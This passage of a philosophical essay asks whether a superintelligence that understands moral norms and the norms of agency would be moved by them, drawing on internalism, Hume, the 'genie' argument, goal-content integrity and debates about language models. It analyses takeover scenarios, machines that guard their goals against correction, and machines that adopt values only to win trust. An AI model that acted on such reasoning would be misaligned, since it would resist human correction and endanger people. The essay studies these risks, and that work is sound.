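If the paperclip maker is unmoved by its own treatise, either the treatise is wrong about the machine's reasons or the machine is not fully rational. Korsgaard's argument lets us keep the second conclusion, which matters to anyone who thinks the norms bind the machine. But it doesn't help us predict what the machine will do. The machine can be indifferent to a norm that still binds it, and its irrationality in this sense need not make it any worse at planning.

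The second conclusion also needs support. Velleman quotes Williams's remark that nobody who builds morality into rational deliberation can "get that conclusion for nothing", and Korsgaard agrees that it requires a justification. Requiring only that a rational agent be inclined to do whatever is rational isn't enough, because it doesn't specify what is rational. Velleman compares this to sending someone to hunt for "the quarry" without saying what animal it is. The paperclip maker could sincerely resolve to do whatever is rational and keep making paperclips.

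Russell objects instead that Korsgaard explains why reasons sometimes fail to move us but not how they ever succeed. When something fails to catch fire, we can look for a cause, such as damp, but we can also ask why dry things burn. Korsgaard thinks no special mechanism is needed, because nobody demands one to explain how a rational person comes to believe the conclusion of a sound argument. Russell replies that action, unlike belief, has to set a body in motion. We can perhaps leave psychologists to explain how this happens in human beings, but the question is hard to ignore for a machine, because its builders would want to know how the treatise's conclusion changes the machine's plans.

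Smith (1988) offers part of an answer in *Reason and Desire*. He thinks that beliefs cannot be motives, because a motive includes having a goal. If a belief doesn't fit the world, we should change the belief, whereas if the world doesn't fit a goal, we have grounds to change the world. But it doesn't follow that beliefs cannot lead a rational agent to new desires. If you believe that it is raining and that rain cancels the match, you will come to believe that the match is off. Your first two beliefs explain the third without being your motives for holding it. Perhaps, in a rational agent, the belief that someone wants help could explain a new desire to help in the same way.

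Even if only desires can move an agent, as Hume thought, reasoning might still give it new desires. Whether it would do so in a rational agent depends on which norms of reason there are. Smith considers a norm that if someone wants something and you can help bring it about, you ought to want to help. If this norm is valid, a paperclip maker that violated it would be irrational in how it treated everyone around it. Smith does not claim that the norm is valid, and Korsgaard's 1986 argument shows only that nobody has yet ruled such norms out.

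### From internalism to a moral superintelligence

The mathematician Olle Häggström combines internalism with two other views to reach a conclusion about superintelligence. His paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) responds to Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a machine clever enough to escape our control would also be clever enough to reconsider its goals. Häggström thinks cleverness alone would not make the machine change them. The machine would also need to be subject to something like the following argument.

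1. Moral realism: there are objective moral truths.
2. Moral knowledge: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Internalism: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what morality requires will act accordingly.
4. Therefore, a superintelligence will act morally.

Häggström calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and he is sceptical of it. His third premise says that moral knowledge compels action, which goes well beyond the internalism that most philosophers discuss. Dung reconstructs the argument with strong internalism in place of this premise. The conclusion is then that a superintelligence, which would know the moral truths, would necessarily have some motivation to act on them.

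Häggström concedes that the Tall Order, if true, would undercut his own case for expecting a paperclip maker to keep its goal. That case assumes that a machine can stably have such a goal, which the Tall Order denies. He also points out that a moral superintelligence might not be good for us. If the true morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible, the machine might replace our brains with something that produces more pleasure per kilogram. An earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019), concluded that criticisms of the orthogonality thesis, including one based on moral realism, are "far from conclusive".

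Philosophers take each of the premises seriously. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41.18% internalism and 44.80% externalism.

These figures do not show how many metaethicists accept both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be as small as 6.53% (65.35 plus 41.18, minus 100) or as large as 41.18%. If the two opinions were unrelated, it would be about 27%. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the overlap smaller than that. This makes sense, because if moral truths are facts about the world, it is puzzling that learning one must motivate you when learning the height of a mountain does not. The survey also had no question about the second premise, though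 Dung thinks few philosophers deny moral knowledge. And someone who accepts only conditional internalism would presumably still have answered "internalism". The number of metaethicists who accept everything the argument needs could therefore be quite small.

### Whether the machine makes a judgement at all

Dung assumes for the sake of argument that strong internalism is true, and argues that the dangerous machine is still possible. Strong internalism rules out a sincere moral judgement without motivation, but it does not imply that the machine makes sincere moral judgements. If the machine states that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist will conclude that its judgement was not sincere, which Dung says is "not comforting."

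The mistake that Dung finds in the argument for a moral superintelligence is like relying on the definition of a genuine banknote to keep forgeries out of a till. If a banknote is genuine only if the central bank issued it, then no forgery is genuine, but people can still print perfect copies.

Strandberg distinguishes two forms of internalism, and Dung's reply works against both because the unmoved machine is possible on either. Some internalists think that a moral judgement is, at least in part, a motivational state. On their view, the machine lacks an ingredient of moral judgement. Others may think only that we don't call something a moral judgement unless motivation accompanies it, in which case the judgement itself may do nothing to produce the motivation. On this view, we would not call the machine's state a moral judgement. Strandberg argues that the second view does not suit conditional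 internalism, because if a judgement motivates only rational agents, something in its content should explain why. But a conditional internalist can also accept that the machine is possible, since it could judge sincerely and fail to meet the condition.

If the machine is not making a moral judgement when it writes "I ought to stop", internalists have to explain what it is doing. One explanation, which Dung takes from R. M. Hare, is that it uses "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense. An anthropologist might say that a widow in a certain village ought to wear white for a year. She is reporting what the villagers' standards require, and feels no pull to enforce the rule or follow it herself. Likewise, the machine may mean only that stopping is what people call "what one ought to do".

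This explanation suits a machine that repeats human opinions better than it suits one that wrote the treatise. The treatise covers cases no human has considered and presumably corrects some of our mistakes, so the machine cannot just be reporting what people think. It might be working out what people would think if they reasoned better. But then it is following the moral arguments wherever they lead, better than we can, and it is harder to see what its understanding lacks except motivation. An internalist can insist that motivation is exactly what it lacks. Externalists will reply that this makes internalism true by stipulation. Svavarsdóttir (2001), in *Author Replies to Critics*, says her work on the subject aimed mainly to undermine the idea that any account of moral judgement must respect the internalist's constraint.

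Dung's reply does have a cost. The following four claims cannot all be true.

- A superintelligence knows every knowable truth.
- Some knowable truths are about what it morally ought to do.
- Anyone who knows such a truth sincerely judges that it is so, and is therefore motivated.
- The superintelligence is not motivated.

Someone who accepts moral realism, moral knowledge and strong internalism, and still thinks the unmoved machine is possible, has to conclude that the machine doesn't know certain moral truths, even though it can state them and defend them against any objection.

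The definition of superintelligence never included the first claim, which helps Dung. A superintelligent system could answer every question in moral philosophy better than we can and still lack whatever turns a correct answer into a sincere judgement. Bostrom anticipated this. In a passage that *the domain of orthogonality* examines closely, he grants that there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. But he says an agent could be superb at choosing means and still lack some faculty that full comprehension requires.

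The ignorance might also be very slight. Someone can know that a glass contains H2O without thinking of the contents as water. Similarly, the machine might know every fact about killing, including whatever fact makes it wrong, without ever thinking of it as wrong in the way that would move it. Whether it then misses a truth depends on how finely we count truths. The machine is equally dangerous either way, so I think Dung can accept that it might miss one. But he cannot accept strong internalism and also describe the machine as knowing but not caring, at least if knowing includes judging, because strong internalism then implies that a machine that does not care does not fully know.

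### How much motivation

Even if the machine judges sincerely and the judgement moves it, internalism implies only that the resulting motivation is greater than zero. A machine that cares about a human life as much as one extra paperclip satisfies strong internalism, but it will still melt down an occupied bridge for paperclips. Häggström's third premise, that moral knowledge compels action, is a much stronger claim.

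Even a weak motive can matter. Bostrom considered what we should do if morality required us to turn the whole accessible universe into matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. He suggested allowing this almost everywhere but keeping the Milky Way for ourselves. A superintelligence with a faint concern for us might make a similar compromise, taking almost everything else but leaving us the Earth, which is a tiny part of the matter it could eventually reach. But a faint concern would probably not be enough if it wanted the Earth's resources first or regarded us as a threat, and we cannot infer from internalism how strong its concern would be.

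A conditional internalist might try to say how much motivation the judgment brings. Strandberg notes that Smith seems to assume that, in a rational agent, each desire is as strong as the reason for it. If such an agent recognised an overwhelming reason to stop, it would have an overwhelming desire to stop. But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the agent being rational in this demanding sense, and we would need some evidence that the machine is.

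### "Ought, as an agent"

The debate so far has been about what someone morally ought to do, but the treatise is about what the machine ought to do as an agent. "I ought, as an agent, to stop" can mean two things. Internalism is much more plausible for one meaning than it is for moral judgments, and much less plausible for the other.

A machine's judgement that it ought to stop can be the conclusion of deliberation, reached after weighing everything it regards as relevant. If someone reached this conclusion and then felt no inclination at all to stop, we would wonder whether she had really reached it. It is far easier to imagine someone saying "I know it's wrong, but so what?" than "I've decided that this is what I should do, all things considered, but so what?" Smith's charge of fetishism also has less force here, since it isn't odd to want to do whatever one has most reason to do. Even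 externalists about morality might accept internalism about judgements of this kind.

Someone who uses the sentence may also be assessing the machine by a constitutive standard, one set by the kind of thing it is, as one might assess a house. Smith now hopes to derive morality from such a standard, on which the best agents reliably do what they have reason to do. Magpies and great white sharks are agents too, but they have no such reasons, because they cannot grasp that they might be open to criticism for ignoring them. The machine that wrote the treatise can grasp this. Smith argues that reflective agents like us are all subject to moral requirements, and this presumably includes the machine.

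But the paperclip maker could accept that it is a poor agent without wanting to be a better one. If it does care about its ranking, that may be because, as Korsgaard and Velleman argued, acting already involves trying to meet the standard. In that case the motive was there before the judgement, and internalism adds little.

Moving from morality to the norms of agency helps Häggström's argument in two ways. If these norms follow from what agency is, a superintelligence could presumably work them out by reflection, and the argument would not need separate moral facts. The survey figures concern morality, so they would then have no direct bearing on the argument. The move also makes Dung's reply harder to apply to every norm, because a machine that never acted on its conclusions about means and ends could not carry out a plan.

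So a superintelligence will very probably be moved by some of its conclusions about what to do. When the paperclip maker concludes that it should melt down the bridge, it does so. To give the machine a motive for stopping, the treatise would have to show it that stopping is the right answer to the question it asks when it deliberates. If that question is only how to make more paperclips, the machine can accept the whole treatise as a correct assessment of agents without ever drawing the conclusion that would move it to stop.

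## The case that it would know and not care

Externalists aren't puzzled by a machine that accepts everything in its treatise and still makes paperclips, because understanding a norm does not supply the desire to follow it. Writers on AI risk reached a similar view by thinking about software, and their slogan is "the genie knows, but doesn't care." People often treat the two arguments as one. But the software argument concerns what humans want, and further argument is needed to apply it to norms that supposedly bind the machine itself.

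### Hume on belief and desire

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that we use reason to work out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and to discover causes and effects, but that neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts, and if he cared nothing about debts or purchases, the total would not move him. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another does not move someone who is indifferent to both.

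Hume then argues that reason cannot oppose a passion either, because only an impulse can hold back another impulse and reason cannot produce one. Reason also cannot show that a passion is false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but anger represents nothing, just as thirst and being over five feet tall represent nothing. Hume concludes that a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when someone chooses means that will not work. He says it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the ...".

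The paperclip maker passes both of Hume's tests, because it has no false beliefs about paperclips and its methods work. This conclusion is stronger than Bostrom's, since he leaves open whether such a machine would be irrational.

Hume can also explain why moral conclusions seem to move us on their own. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reasoning. When someone works out that she ought to help a neighbour and then helps, it may feel as if the conclusion moved her, when in fact a calm benevolence did. If Hume is right, introspection is a poor guide to whether a moral conclusion alone would move a machine, because a person whose benevolence is always present cannot tell by looking inward what the conclusion would have done without it.

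Philosophers who reject Hume's view have looked for cases where a belief motivates someone without the help of a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from Russ Shafer-Landau, about a woman who enrols in law school convinced that she wants to be a lawyer. After a summer of carpentry she realises that she never did, and drops out. Shafer-Landau thinks she enrolled because of a mistaken belief about her desires. Humeans reply that she probably wanted to please her parents, or wanted the salary. Cases like this rarely settle the matter, because almost any human act can be plausibly explained by some desire.

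### The amoralist

In *Externalist Moral Realism* (1989), David Brink thinks we can imagine someone who accepts moral claims about an issue and is completely indifferent to it, though he grants that we would find this odd. *The Amoralist Challenge to Internalism* (2005) quotes him on someone who regards certain demands as moral, and not just as what society calls moral, and "yet remains unmoved". The post gives the example of this person agreeing that an act would be right but saying that he doesn't care about morality, only about what is best for himself. We would understand him, though we might find him disgusting.

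Brink explains ordinary moral motivation by widely shared facts about human psychology, such as sympathy. These facts make moral motivation common and predictable but not necessary, and they may not hold for a machine. Bostrom points out that even Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different to us, had nearly identical brains. Even an intelligent alien would probably have motives to do with food, injury or offspring because it evolved, but an artificial mind need not have any of these. So if Brink is right about why people are reliably moved by morality, we have no reason to expect the same of a superintelligence.

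Svavarsdóttir offers an argument that depends less on what we can imagine. Her example is Patrick, who seems good at moral reasoning but shows no sign of caring whether he acts on his conclusions. As Wallace (2001) explains, she treats Patrick's behaviour as something to investigate empirically. He might have a moral motive too weak to show, or he might have none. She finds it more plausible that he has none, but her argument requires only that this be a serious possibility. Anyone who rules out a hypothesis in advance must justify doing so, and she thinks internalists can rule this one out only by assuming internalism.

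Robert Johnson replied that we do not really believe Patrick has accepted the moral judgement. He argued that Virginia, who in the example is trying to win Patrick's support, would keep describing the injustice to him as though he had not yet accepted that it was one. Svavarsdóttir suspects that many of us would give up on Patrick. Those who persisted might be hoping that the details would stir some feeling in him, and they could hope for this even if he had accepted the judgement all along.

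Internalists reply that the amoralist is not what he seems, and *Motivational Internalism and Amoralism* (2013) argues that the examples tacitly rely on assumptions that internalists have no reason to accept.

Wallace agrees that Patrick is possible, but says the description fits two different people. Patrick might accept that he is obliged to help persecuted strangers, accept that this counts strongly in favour of helping, and still not care, perhaps because he is depressed. Wallace would call this Patrick irrational. Or Patrick might accept the obligation but deny that it gives him any reason to act. Wallace thinks this describes most moral cynics, and he sees no conceptual mistake in that denial.

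The paperclip maker cannot so easily be a cynic of this kind, because it concludes in its treatise that the norms of agency bind it. If it also believes that they give it a reason to stop, Wallace would have to call it irrational for being unmoved. Svavarsdóttir might doubt that it believes this. She tentatively suggests that accepting something as a reason involves being ready to give it weight in deliberation, and that this readiness comes from a prior commitment to the values behind it. A machine without that commitment could still write "this norm binds me", but it would be recording a fact about agents, including itself, that it never uses in deciding what to do. The amoralist makes it plausible that someone can grasp a moral norm and be unmoved, but for norms of agency, externalists need the stranger case of an agent that records that a norm binds it and never deliberates from it.

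### The genie

Suppose someone tells a superintelligence to maximise human pleasure, and it puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014) argues in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* that this story is inconsistent, because the machine is so clever that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that benevolence might involve forcing people into something violently against their will. In earlier discussions, he argued more bluntly that a machine so confused about pleasure would also be confused about which end of a weapon to point at its enemies, so it would be no threat.

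In 2013 Rob Bensinger replied to the blunter version in the essay that popularized the slogan. He imagines someone who asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The genie knew what he meant, probably better than he did, but it did not care. It was neither stupid nor weak, and nobody had made it malicious. Its picture of the world included an accurate account of his values, just as it included one of the tides, but a different part of its design determined what it pursued.

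Bensinger's genie pursues exactly the goal that its programmers gave it, which is different from the goal they had in mind. The slogan can wrongly suggest that the genie disobeys out of indifference.

Bensinger argues that it is hard to program a superintelligence to do what we mean, because programmers must write its goals before it exists. They write them into an early version, which he calls the seed. The seed may be unable to understand "do what we mean", and the programmers cannot yet ask a superintelligence for help, so they have to spell the instruction out in code, relying on their own imperfect grasp of what meaning is. The seed then improves itself until it understands us perfectly, but its goals still come from what the programmers wrote.

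Telling a seed AI to replace its goals once it is clever enough to recognise better ones does not help either. The programmers would have to give it a test for "better", and a mistake in the test would carry over into the new goals. The mature machine could spot the mistake, foresee how much the programmers would regret it, and know how to correct it. But it would have no motive to do so unless the seed already contained some concern for what the programmers really wanted.

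Bensinger does not claim that a machine could never care about our intentions. He thinks that finding a way to make it care would be solving the problem, not avoiding it. (He also argues that the world corrects a machine's mistaken predictions more readily than its mistaken values.)

### Our intentions and the machine's own norms

Bensinger's essay concerns only human intentions. Almost nobody thinks that knowing what someone else wants must give you a motive to provide it. A chess player who sees exactly what her opponent wants isn't tempted to help. So Bensinger can separate the genie's beliefs from its goals without much controversy.

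That separation is much more controversial when the machine is thinking about what it ought to do. Internalists hold that a sincere judgement about what one ought to do differs from a belief about the tides because it must motivate to some degree. Someone who treats the machine's conclusions about its own obligations as only part of its picture of the world has assumed that Hume was right, and the genie example gives no independent reason to think so.

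Bensinger's point about the seed faces a different problem. Engineers have to give a machine a concern for human intentions, because nothing else will. But constitutivists think anything that acts already has a concern for the norms of agency, so nobody needs to add one. If they are right, every seed that grows into an agent contains a motive to meet those norms from the start.

That motive need not protect us. The paperclip maker already takes effective means to its ends, and nobody has managed to derive respect for persons from the aims every agent has. Bensinger's reasoning applies almost unchanged to respect for persons. If the seed had no concern for persons, and its other aims do not require such concern, the machine can understand the norm completely and have no motive to adopt it.

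Alan Gewirth did claim to have such a derivation. He argued that every agent must act in accordance with all other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and András Kornai has used his argument as a starting point for thinking about the morality of AI. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, mentions both but stays out of the dispute about ethics. He asks what would follow if no highly capable system could have a certain goal, such as making paperclips, and finds the consequences extraordinarily hard to believe. A being with unlimited intelligence that wanted paperclips would have to fail whenever it tried to design an efficient real-world machine that wanted them too. A human society that spent a million years on the same project would also have to fail, and no training or evolution could ever produce such a machine.

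This is a good argument against the view that every capable system will comply with Gewirth's norm. It does not show that the norm fails to bind the system, or that a genuine agent could be completely unmoved by it. Armstrong counts a system as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a system that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has making ice cream as one of its goals. Korsgaard could agree that engineers might build such a system but still deny that it acts.

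### If Hume is wrong

Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate on their own. The fear of a paperclip maker therefore does not depend on Hume being right.

- **Overriding desires.** The agent might have standing desires strong enough to outweigh anything its beliefs contribute. After finishing its treatise, the paperclip maker would feel some pull to stop, but its desire for paperclips would win.
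- **Missing beliefs.** An agent might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. The paperclip maker can state and defend the norms, but perhaps, as Dung argued, it never sincerely judges that it ought to follow them.
- **An alien design.** Engineers might build a system in which nothing works like a human belief or desire. Bostrom suggests that we could call this an "optimization process". It could still find and carry out effective plans, and a theory of how beliefs motivate would have nothing in it to apply to.

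Strictly speaking, none of these machines knows the norms and doesn't care about them. The one with overriding desires cares a little, and the one without the motivating beliefs does not fully know the norms. It is unclear whether the alien system can be said to know or care. Only on a view like Hume's could a machine fully know the norms and not care about them. But in every case, the people on the bridge are in the same danger if the machine wants to melt the bridge down.

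The same goes for a machine that lacks some faculty needed for full rationality. Bostrom thinks it matters whether a system's behaviour is rational or justified, but he warns that we should not overlook very powerful systems that fail these tests.

### Why it would keep its goal

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that the paperclip maker would change its final goals after reading its own treatise. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so those goals give it a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity.

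Suppose the machine expects to make a trillion paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a billion if it adopts respect for persons. It compares these futures by its present goal, so adopting respect for persons looks like a loss of 999 billion paperclips. The reformed machine would be glad of the change, but that doesn't count in the decision because the machine doesn't have those values yet. Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. If you stopped wanting that, you might join the other side, so the change would be bad by the standard of your present goal.

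The argument assumes that the agent judges the change only by its present goal. Dung explicitly assumes that the system has a single final goal, which does not include moral adequacy. Internalists and constitutivists can both reply that the machine also has a motive that does not come from its desire for paperclips. Goal-content integrity does not refute this reply, but it explains why a machine without such a motive would be unlikely to acquire one by reflection. Even a machine with a weak motive of this kind might protect its main goal against it.

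Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might change its goals because others have preferences about what it wants, or because it already wants to become the sort of agent that has, say, compassion. It might drop part of a goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. It might also adopt a new final goal to win trust. If potential partners could inspect its goals, they might refuse to deal with a machine that would break its promises whenever doing so served those goals. The paperclip maker could then start to value keeping its promises for its own sake, even though it made the change to get more paperclips.

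A machine that had been indifferent to a norm could come to be moved by it this way. But this works only while others have something the machine needs and can check what it values. A superintelligence that could take what it wanted would have little reason to reassure anyone. A machine that did adopt a norm this way would adopt whichever one its partners demanded, even if it had not shown that the norm binds every agent.

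### Loosemore's reply

Loosemore was not satisfied with the distinction between knowing and caring. In his 2014 paper, he accuses the writers who tell these stories of assuming a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". If the programmers discovered the dopamine plan, they could tell the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a plan so contrary to their intentions is obviously an example. For the story to continue, the machine would have to answer that it doesn't care. It would then be acting as though it were infallible, even though a superintelligence would know that it was fallible, because its concepts have vague boundaries, its estimates contain errors, and it often has to cut its searches short.

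Loosemore argues in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, that a machine that ignored such a large inconsistency would presumably have ignored others during its development, and so would never have become superintelligent. If it did get close to superintelligence, it would notice the flaw and recommend a redesign. He favours a design in which very many weak constraints jointly determine what the system does, so that no single goal statement can send it badly wrong. He notes that about seven billion systems of this kind already exist, in the form of human beings, whereas nobody has built a generally intelligent machine that reasons from explicit goal statements.

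One of the first replies to the longer version points out a gap in the argument. Suppose the programmers meant to define benevolence but wrote a formula, B001, that the dopamine plan satisfies. The machine can be entirely humble about its reasoning. It can agree that B001 is not what anyone means by benevolence and that the programmers made a mistake. But the machine itself has made no mistake, because it was trying to maximise B001, not to find out what benevolence is, and the dopamine plan does maximise B001. Hume had made the same point about passions: evidence can show that a belief is false, but it cannot contradict a goal that represents nothing.

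Loosemore's argument is stronger when applied to a machine whose goal refers to something it could be wrong about, such as "whatever the programmers meant by happiness". For that machine, the programmers' protests are evidence that its plan will fail. So whether a machine can doubt its goal depends on how it represents the goal, which we can't learn from a general theory of intelligence.

Loosemore says he is accusing the machine of inconsistency, not of violating human morality. His argument loosely resembles constitutivism, since he hopes to get safe behaviour from a standard that any intelligent system must meet. It also has the same weakness. A paperclip maker that admitted it was fallible would check its calculations about steel, but would not wonder whether paperclips are worth making.

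### Goals that nobody wrote

Bensinger wrote as though programmers would state a machine's goals in code. Developers of language models such as GPT-4 instead train a network to predict huge amounts of human text, and then adjust its behaviour, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. This changes the order of events on which Bensinger relied, because the model already has a good grasp of what people mean when developers start adjusting its behaviour, and they can use that understanding.

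Critics have concluded that his argument shows only that a machine with a particular design might not care. Defenders reply that every program follows some basic procedure, which determines what the system will pursue whether or not anyone wrote it as a goal. The critics answer that this stretches the word "goal", because a program that crashes is following its code but isn't trying to crash.

Matthew Barnett renewed the dispute in 2023 with *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. People were asking whether GPT-4's ability to follow directions and respect moral limits should lead Bensinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to think alignment is easier than they had expected. Barnett argues that specifying human values in a form a computer can use has proved easier than the three expected, since a developer can now ask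 a language model about those values. He does not say that the three had expected AI to misunderstand human values.

His opponents replied that even if a developer defined a goal as "whatever GPT-4 would call good", they would still have to make some system pursue it. Others thought the two sides meant different things by "human values". GPT-4 can report roughly what people say they value, whereas the institute's writers often meant what humanity would value after ideal reflection.

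*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, applies the slogan to language models. The optimist shows GPT-4 producing a conversation in which an AI willingly accepts correction. The pessimist calls this roleplay, because with different instructions the model would just as readily claim to be a cat or a rock. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allows that GPT-4 may predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour has generalised in the natural way. He adds that this does not immediately imply smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align.

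The pessimist is right that a model can write a character's lines without sharing the character's motives. But the genie stood out because it acted disastrously despite understanding perfectly. If a model behaves well across many new situations, and doesn't just describe good behaviour, then the claim that it knows but doesn't care needs separate evidence, because otherwise the claim would be compatible with any behaviour.

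By 2026 some writers thought that the original problem of conveying our intent to a computer was solved. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) holds that we could not do this ten years ago and now we can. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, point out that no major benchmark measures whether an AI does what you mean. If you ask a friend for coffee, they won't bring you a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's cup. A model might know that you want neither and still bring the beans, so we need it to act on our intent as well as understand it.

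The good behaviour of language models may also be weaker evidence against the genie if developers train the next systems differently. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes the helpfulness and honesty of today's models to their imitation of human text. It predicts that later AI will rely on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever earns it reward, and that such systems will treat people as a resource to exploit. If this is right, later AI will resemble the literal-minded genie that many researchers now mock.

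In 2026 the idea of knowing without caring also appeared on the optimists' side. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had objected to the assumption that AI models single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. In the debate that followed, one participant compared two programming agents. An agent that looks for the actions most likely to get the software written will notice that taking over the world is one option. An agent that has learned to do the things that produce good code could follow the argument for taking over the world, find no flaw in it, and go back to coding. It will care about the argument's conclusion only if its training has shaped it to care. A critic replied that choosing whatever means work is so effective that, even if one developer avoids building a system that does this, another could build a more powerful one that does.

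So the externalist's principle can be reassuring as well as alarming. It implies that the paperclip maker may be unmoved by a treatise on respect for persons, and the coder by one on the advantages of seizing power. The coder is a harder case for anyone who thinks that every agent must be moved by the means-end norm. If its goal is to get the software written, it is ignoring a means that it knows would help. Perhaps it has no such goal, only a disposition to write good code, but then it is less clearly an agent in the constitutivists' sense.

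## The case that understanding and good motivation develop together

Some philosophers think that understanding the norms of agency and being well motivated tend to develop together. In a similar way, someone could speak fluent French while knowing nothing about France, but hardly anyone does, because people learn the language from French books, films and friends. These philosophers can accept that an agent could write a flawless treatise on the norms of agency and still care only about making paperclips, but doubt that anyone is likely to build such an agent.

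The orthogonality thesis does not contradict these arguments, because it concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim.

### A shared root

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) asks how a machine might learn to detect ethically relevant features of a situation, such as who would be harmed, and to respond to them appropriately. If engineers added ethical principles to a machine that was already intelligent, someone could presumably remove them and leave its intelligence intact. Railton suggests that responsiveness to ethics might instead come from the same source as responsiveness to evidence, so that removing it would seriously damage the machine's ability to solve other kinds of problems.

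Railton's evidence is mostly about small children. An infant depends on the people around her, so she has to learn to predict them. She does this better once she represents their goals and beliefs as theirs rather than as copies of her own. Railton compares this to the way foraging animals build maps of their surroundings that do not depend on where they are standing. A child may build her map of the social world only to predict people, but ethical judgement needs the same map because it requires knowing how an action would affect others. By three or four, children in a range of cultures will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

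A con artist needs this map too, so having it cannot be enough for good motivation. Railton's argument bears on motives through what it says about trust. An infant cannot check whether her eyes and memory are reliable without using them, so she has to rely on them provisionally and correct her expectations as she goes. She also has to rely on people before they have proved trustworthy, or she would never have the experiences that could show her whom to trust. Children also cooperate by default. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger finish a task without encouragement or the promise of a reward. A two-year-old is about as good at solving problems alone as a chimpanzee of the same age, but she can join others in a shared task and split the rewards, which even adult chimpanzees do not do spontaneously. Railton thinks this explains why humans have spread across the planet and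 chimpanzees have not.

Dung objects that this argument is about moral abilities, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. To undermine the thesis, he says, one would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. This is a fair test, but Railton's argument comes closer to meeting it than Dung allows. Curiosity, as Railton describes it, is a motive to learn that goes beyond any more specific purpose, and a willingness to cooperate is also a motive. If no machine could become generally intelligent without them, intelligence would require some motives. Dung also leaves open whether developers could train a machine to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks using just any reward.

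But this evidence doesn't show that a machine would have to cooperate for other people's sake. It could trust people at first, adjust its trust based on the results, and deal honestly with them only while it had something to learn. Railton grants that Machiavellian people can do well by exploiting others, but replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is much easier than building and sustaining one. For example, self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive safely much sooner than cars that each used their own data to gain an advantage. But a superintelligence would not have to build such a community, because humans have already built one and written down much of what it knows. A million copies of the paperclip maker could also share everything with one another and care about nobody else.

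Railton also offers evidence about adults. Brain-imaging studies suggest that moral judgement relies on the same network as memory, imagining possible futures and working out what other people think, rather than on a special moral region. In his polls of students, about 80% say you should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, but about 75% say you should not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Some psychologists think people recoil from killing someone with their own muscles. To test this, Railton described a case in which you beckon to a man who cannot see the trolley, so that he steps onto the track and stops it with his body. You never touch him, but 60% to 70% of students still say you should not beckon.

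The students' answers about trust follow the same pattern. Most would trust a roommate less after learning that he had pushed the man or beckoned to him, but not after learning that he had diverted the trolley. Railton concludes that people judge an action partly by asking what kind of person would do it, using the same models that help them predict one another. He calls the polls only suggestive. Even if he is right, the polls show that general intelligence provides what people need to make moral judgements, not that anyone able to make those judgements will care about them.

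The argument is strongest for machines that still depend on people. Kiener writes in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022* that Railton is mainly concerned with these machines, rather than with a superintelligence that could vastly outperform us.

### Learning what to want

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the paperclip maker's goal is much harder to write down than it looks. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible needs to know whether staples count, whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or would snap as soon as anyone used it, and whether clips count if nobody could ever use them because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. Programmers cannot answer every such question in advance, so Petersen concludes that the machine would have to learn its final goal. Bostrom accepts this about any machine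 we hope to give human values.

It is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal, because learning requires a standard of correctness. If a machine changes its goal because the old one fell short of some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If there was no standard, the change was arbitrary and the machine learned nothing. Petersen calls this problem "Hume's dilemma".

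He answers that the standard is coherence, which can guide reasoning but is too formal to count as a goal. A coherent reasoner adjusts its beliefs and goals until they fit together, and treats none of them as fixed. If its goal both requires and forbids clips shorter than 20 nanometres, it has to find a tiebreaker. If it learns that some material does not exist, it drops the goal of making clips from that material.

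People seem to reason like this too. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we could say that he has a new final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and has found a better way to be happy. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between these descriptions. This matters because Bostrom's defence of the orthogonality thesis separates skill at choosing means from the choice of final goals.

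### Hortense and her thugs

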